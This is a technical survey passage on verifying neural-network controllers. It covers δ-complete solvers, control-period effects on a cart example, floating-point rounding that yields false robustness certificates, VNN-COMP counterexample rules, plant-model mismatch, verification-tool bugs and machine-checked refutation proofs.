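Some solvers accept differential equations and nonlinear functions directly, but check satisfiability only up to a numerical tolerance. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) introduced this approach. The user supplies a formula and a small positive number δ, which here is the tolerance, not the violation margin. The solver returns either "unsatisfiable", meaning that the formula has no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", meaning that a weakened version, which allows numerical errors of up to δ, has one.

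If the formula describes a violating run, "unsatisfiable" proves that no such run exists, but "δ-satisfiable" proves only that a weakened version of the formula is true. As *SReach* (2014) notes, a formula implies its weakened version, but not the other way round. When the original is false and the weakened version is true, the solver may return either answer. *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014) calls a "δ-satisfiable" answer in this case a "false alarm".

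For example, if the cart's limit is 1.085, the specification holds, because its runs stay within about 1.083. Suppose a solver checks, with δ = 0.01, whether any run reaches x ≤ −1.085. The weakened condition is x ≤ −1.075, which the run from (1, 0) satisfies. The solver can therefore return "δ-satisfiable" even though the system is safe.

This tolerance makes the method widely applicable. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) shows that the weakened question is decidable for a wide range of nonlinear hybrid systems, including cases where the original question isn't robust.

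Asking for a larger violation solves only part of the problem. If the user asks for x ≤ −1.095, the weakened inequality is x ≤ −1.085, which would still be a real violation. But the solver may also weaken the equations. An update such as xₖ₊₁ = 0.995 xₖ + 0.1 vₖ then has to hold only to within 0.01, so the solver can return a sequence of states that no run follows. Ratschan considers relaxed equations acceptable in many applications, but here the equations define how the plant behaves, so a sequence that satisfies them only approximately does not by itself prove a violation. The solver's starting state is still a useful candidate, and verified simulation can test whether the true run from it leaves the safe set.

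## What the certificate says about the deployed controller

A certificate of violation is a proof about equations. The engineer who asked for it usually wants to know about a program on a processor and about the machine that the program steers. There are three separate claims here:

- the mathematical model violates the specification;
- the model still violates it when the network runs as the deployed program, with that program's timing and rounding;
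- the physical system violates it.

The certificate proves only that the model violates the specification. Extending the result to the program requires the model to have the correct control period, and a bound on the network's rounding errors. Extending it to the physical system also requires a bound on the errors in the plant's equations. All of these conclusions assume that the tool that computed the enclosures has no bugs.

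### Continuous and sampled feedback

With continuous feedback, a cart starting at rest from x = 1 would follow x = cos t and stay within the limit of 1.05. Holding the force constant for 0.1 seconds at a time causes the violation at 3 seconds.

For a general control period h, the update matrix has determinant 1 + h²/2, so each period multiplies the size of the swing by √(1 + h²/2). The cart needs about π/h periods to reach the far side. By then its swing has grown by a factor of about e^(πh/4), which gives these distances:

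| Control period (seconds) | Furthest distance from the origin |
|---|---|
| continuous | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 1.040 |
| 0.06 | 1.048 |
| 0.10 | 1.082 |

This run breaks the limit only if the control period is longer than about 0.062 seconds, so a certificate computed for 0.1 seconds doesn't apply to a controller with a period of 0.05 seconds. The period doesn't have to be exactly 0.1 seconds, though. For any constant period between 0.09 and 0.11 seconds, the cart still breaks the limit, getting at least 1.073 from the origin. Computing time can also delay the commands. If each one takes effect a full period late, as in the ACAS Xu model, the average lag rises from half a period to one and a half periods, and the cart's swings grow about three times as fast.

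In the competition's single pendulum, by contrast, immrax reports a violation with continuous feedback, while the three tools that keep the sample-and-hold prove that the controller meets the specification. The immrax run is an ordinary simulation that starts with an angle of 1.175 and an angular velocity of 0.2. The angle is still above the permitted maximum of 1 at 0.5 seconds, when the requirement begins. Sasaki and colleagues do not analyse why the results differ. One plausible reason is that a held torque responds to a slightly earlier, larger angle and so pushes the pendulum back a little harder.

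Treating the feedback as continuous hides the cart's violation and appears to create one for the pendulum, so neither continuous nor sampled feedback is a conservative substitute for the other.

A very short control period makes safety harder to prove. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that a shorter period means more steps for the same stretch of time, and each step adds approximation error. Earlier studies of a system that steers a taxiing aircraft found that the region they could prove safe shrank as the control frequency rose, although a faster controller normally performs better.

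ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore analyse the limit in which the network acts continuously. They divide the state space into cells and fit a linear formula to the network's output around each one. They add an uncertainty to each formula to cover its largest difference from the network's output. A separate network verifier can check this difference. CORA then computes where the aircraft can go from each cell. If the aircraft could leave the region where the formula is valid, the method enlarges that region and repeats the calculation.

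This method is for proving safety. The added uncertainty allows runs that the real network never produces, so a path from a starting cell to an unsafe one does not prove a violation. A single run under continuous feedback is easier to use for a refutation, because it solves the ordinary differential equation x′ = f(x, N(x)). A guaranteed integrator can enclose that run directly if the activation functions are smooth. ReLU networks need more care, because the Taylor remainder uses derivatives that do not exist at a kink.

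ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues call infinite frequency "the most accurate possible model". That is doubtful for a digital controller with a known period, as the cart example shows. The model should match the hardware's timing.

### Rounding inside the network

The enclosures in a certificate normally contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network typically computes in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verification should not target the exact network, because nobody deploys it. It gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. The order of operations also matters. In double precision, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0. Two programs with the same weights can therefore produce different outputs.

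In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how often this gap produces false certificates of robustness. An image classifier is robust at a given image if it gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of that image. The certifier he tested computes the difference between the best class's score and each other score, and certifies the image if every difference exceeds Lε, where L bounds how fast that difference can change. The certifier is formally proved correct and uses exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

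Murray first looked for any false certificates in three single-precision classifiers trained on the image sets MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. His search crossed the boundary between two classes and closed in on it by repeated halving. It found 30 false certificates for each classifier, at distances ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision, the distances were between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. These distances are far smaller than those used in practice. At the usual values of ε, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

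He then altered the networks. He added a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and a compensating constant to the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two cancel almost perfectly. In single precision the large numbers leave large rounding errors behind after the subtraction. The MNIST classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but false certificates now appeared at the usual distances:

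| Altered classifier | ε | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower bounds, because the search can miss cases.

Rounding can undermine a certificate of violation just as it can undermine Murray's certificates of safety. The exact loop may leave the safe set by a tiny margin while the deployed loop stays inside. For the cart, suppose the deployed network's force differs from the exact one by at most η at every reading. The error changes the position most if it always pushes in the same direction, and a constant push of η moves the position at 3 seconds by 2.0703 η. The violation margin is 0.0203, so the violation still occurs for any η below about 0.0098. Storing the position in single precision causes an error of at most 0.00000006, which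 is too small to prevent the violation. But a violation with a margin of 0.0000001 might not occur in the deployed loop, even if its certificate for the exact network is correct.

Murray's alteration also works on the cart. Let the network compute

u = ReLU(10⁶ − x) − 10⁶,

which equals −x in exact arithmetic. Single-precision numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so the force can be wrong by up to 1/32. In the worst case this moves the cart by 0.065 at 3 seconds, about three times the margin. Calculating the rounded run step by step puts the cart at −1.071, so the violation does survive, because the errors largely cancel. The certificate for the exact network doesn't prove that. A proof has to follow the rounded forces, which is possible because a narrow enclosure of the position usually leaves only one multiple of 1/16 to which the force can round.

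In less extreme cases, it is enough to widen the set of control inputs U_k at each reading by a bound on the network's rounding error. Murray derives such a bound layer by layer:

D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ,

where D_ℓ bounds the difference between the exact and rounded outputs of layer ℓ. The factor α_ℓ is the most that the layer can magnify an earlier error, and β_ℓ is the new rounding error. The bound holds whatever order the program uses to add up the products in a layer. It covers ReLU but not sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent, because evaluating those functions causes rounding errors of its own.

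On most of the classifiers Murray tested, allowing for rounding only slightly reduces the share of images his certifier can certify. The share falls from 95.74 to 95.50 percent for MNIST, but from 46.12 to 18.90 percent for CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a double-precision run of the same network raises the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95 percent. Allowing for rounding should affect a certificate of violation less, because it covers one narrow run instead of a whole ball of inputs.

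For a controller that chooses from a list of commands, the gap between the two best scores must also exceed their combined rounding errors at every reading.

### Counterexample checks in the neural-network competition

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has had to decide what counts as a violation in finite precision. It tests networks without a plant, so a counterexample is a single input that satisfies the specification's input conditions and leads to a forbidden output.

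When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some tools gave outputs that differed from the reference program's, and others gave no outputs. The organisers discarded all reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs with ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running networks. They awarded 10 points for a correct verdict and deducted 150 for an incorrect one.

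Earlier editions also allowed a small tolerance on the specification's constraints. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this rule was flawed because relaxing the constraints changes the problem. One tool could correctly prove the original property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to the relaxed version.

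The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run each submitted input in a fixed environment, with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU. If the output violates the requirement without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that claimed the property holds. If the output violates the requirement only with an absolute tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against the others. This tolerance is much stricter than the falsification competition's 0.1 for the magnet.

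Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds. Very close to the boundary, the verdict can depend on details of how the program runs the network. Fixing the program's version makes the verdict reproducible, but the verdict can still depend on the implementation.

Such a re-run shows what one program outputs for one input. This is direct evidence about deployed software, which a certificate for the exact network does not provide. However, a re-run would not be enough for a closed loop, because after the first control period a certificate gives only an enclosure of the state, and running the network once does not cover every state in that enclosure.

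### Errors in the plant's equations

No differential equation describes a real machine exactly. Friction, worn parts and imprecise measurements of mass all change the motion. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe the usual remedy, conformant synthesis, which adds a disturbance to the idealised model that is large enough to cover the behaviour of the real system. The plant becomes

x′ = f(x, u) + d(t),

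where the mismatch d(t) is unknown but each of its entries stays between −δ and δ.

To include the mismatch in an enclosure, the program replaces f(B, u) with f(B, u) + [−δ, δ] in the test for the rough box. At the end of the period, it widens the tight box by about δh in each direction, plus a little for growth during the period. For the pendulum step calculated earlier, a mismatch of 0.01 makes the velocity uncertain by about 0.0005 either way, which is more than 400 times the width from the integration. Extra digits and shorter steps don't reduce this uncertainty, so the bound on the mismatch often determines whether a violation carries over to the physical system.

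A certificate may use the worst disturbance that the specification covers, but it can't use the worst mismatch d, because the real machine has one particular mismatch and the engineer doesn't know which. If the violation occurs for only some values of d, the real machine may have one of the harmless values. The violation therefore has to occur for every admissible d, so the enclosure must include all of them and still lie wholly outside the safe set.

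For the cart, let v′ = u + d. The effect of d on the position at 3 seconds is at most 2.0703 δ, as it was for rounding:

- If δ = 0.005, the position is between −1.081 and −1.059, so every admissible cart violates the limit.
- If δ = 0.01, the upper end at 3 seconds is −1.0496 and the check is inconclusive. At 3.1 seconds it is about −1.060, which proves the violation.
- If δ = 0.02, no choice of time works. A cart with a constant push of 0.02 to the right turns back at about −1.040 and never breaks the limit.

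In the last case a tighter enclosure wouldn't help, because some of the admissible carts are safe from this starting state. But different starting states can lead to violations in different parts of the mismatch range. The physical system violates the specification as long as each possible mismatch has some allowed starting state that leads to a violation.

The unicycle benchmark shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. Its speed equation includes a term w between −0.0001 and 0.0001, which Sasaki and colleagues call a "bounded error". If w is a disturbance that the controller must withstand, we can choose its value when constructing a certificate. If w represents what the designers don't know about the car, the certificate must hold for all its possible values.

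Sensors add another error, because the network receives a measurement instead of the true state. The program therefore widens the enclosure E_k by the sensor's error before passing it through the network. A constant error in the cart's measured position changes the force by the same amount, so at 3 seconds the violation still holds for position errors of up to about 0.0098. The cart's starting position can't be exactly x = 1 in practice, which is a good reason to certify a small box of starting states.

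The weak point is the bound δ. Engineers estimate it from recorded runs, which can show that a bound is too small but not that it is large enough for every future run. The problem is worse for controllers that use camera images. In the taxiing study, a generative network produces runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Results about that model apply to the generated images, but not necessarily to those from a real camera.

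An engineer can use the certificate to choose a physical test, which is to run the machine from the certified start. If the machine leaves the safe set, the test shows the violation without relying on a model. If it stays inside, and the certificate allowed for model mismatch, rounding and sensor error, then at least one of the bounds on those errors is wrong, or the deployed program differs from the network in the certificate.

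### Bugs in the tool

Software can compute an enclosure incorrectly even when the underlying mathematics is correct. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) state in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* that no zonotope-based reachability tool has been formally verified. Besides rounding, they are concerned that developers write the numerical code for speed, which makes proving it correct prohibitively laborious.

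Commercial tools have similar problems. Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, tested whether verification tools interpret Simulink models the same way Simulink's own simulator does. They generated small models from ten basic block types and compared the results bit by bit. The 2020 version of Simulink Design Verifier, the official tool, passed 94 percent of the tests, and the 2025 version passed 96 percent. Some of the failures were error messages or timeouts, but others were wrong results. A second tool passed every test after its developers had fixed many bugs with the help of the testing.

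In one of their examples, the result of multiplying 127 by 2 in 8-bit integers depends on the block's overflow setting. The result is −2 if the block lets the number wrap around and 127 if it stops at the largest value. A verification tool that works with ideal numbers would return 254, which neither setting produces.

A test that needs little computation can expose some bugs in an enclosure tool. ACT, one of the tools in VNN-COMP 2026, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the outputs lie within the computed bounds. The same test works for a closed loop, where something is wrong if an accurate simulation clearly leaves the enclosures. Passing the test doesn't prove that the enclosures are valid.

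Agreement between independent tools is stronger evidence than a result from one tool. CORA and JuliaReach both enclosed violating runs of the double pendulum and the airplane. CORA is written in MATLAB and JuliaReach in Julia, and they represent sets differently, so a coding error in one is unlikely to recur in the other. But both groups start from the same benchmark files, and an error in those files would affect both results.

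That risk is real, because the closed-loop competition shares its plants as plain code and its specifications as a text file, which each group translates for its own tool. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format like VNN-LIB, which VNN-COMP uses. But the original version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so every group wrote its own reader and the tools accepted slightly different files. The version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and ready-made readers for several programming languages.

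### Machine-checked proofs

A theorem prover makes it possible to trust a result without trusting the tool that found it. Hellwig and colleagues use KeYmaera X, which checks proofs in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine differential equations with program steps. Their model is a sample-and-hold loop.

Their pipeline lets fast, unverified software do the searching and has the prover check the results. This works well for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a proof needs to show that the zonotope c₁ + G₁ζ lies inside the zonotope c₂ + G₂ζ. A sufficient witness is a matrix Γ and a vector β with

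G₁ = G₂Γ and c₁ − c₂ = G₂β,

where in each row the absolute values of the entries of Γ and β add up to at most 1. Every point of the first zonotope then equals c₂ + G₂(β + Γζ), and all the entries of β + Γζ lie in [−1, 1], so the point is in the second zonotope. Finding Γ and β takes an optimiser, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. For the differential equation, Hellwig and colleagues derive Taylor models with error bounds inside the logic itself.

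The published theorems prove only safety. They use statements of the form [α]P, which means P holds after every run of the program α. The pipeline uses them to show that a control envelope, which lists the permitted inputs for each state, keeps the system safe forever.

The logic can also express a refutation, because "not [α]P" means that some run of α ends in a state where P is false. The proof is simpler for a loop without free choices. The prover can show that a run from the chosen start reaches 3 seconds, and that every such run is outside the safe set at that time. Existence must be proved because, if the solution broke down before 3 seconds, the statement about every run would be true only because no such run existed. A successful Picard test at each step proves that the run exists.

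A refutation could use the Taylor models and the containment check with little change, but a proof about a neural-network controller would also have to cover the network's computation. For a ReLU network and a narrow enclosure, this is mostly exact arithmetic on the weights, because nearly every neuron's input has the same sign throughout the enclosure. Networks with sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent activations also need proved bounds on the exponential function.

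Murray's results have a machine-checked proof in the theorem prover Rocq, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that has not been proved correct. He checked that its exact-arithmetic part reproduced the outputs of the earlier verified certifier on three classifiers. He had to avoid TensorFlow, a common program for running networks, because it replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero, which his main theory does not allow.

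A checker for refutations could be smaller than either system, since it only has to check one run. For the cart, the only fact about differential equations it needs is the exact update formula. The entries of the matrix A are all rational (199/200, 1/10, −1/10 and 1), so multiplying by A thirty times in exact arithmetic gives the position at 3 seconds as a fraction, and comparing that fraction with −21/20 completes the proof.
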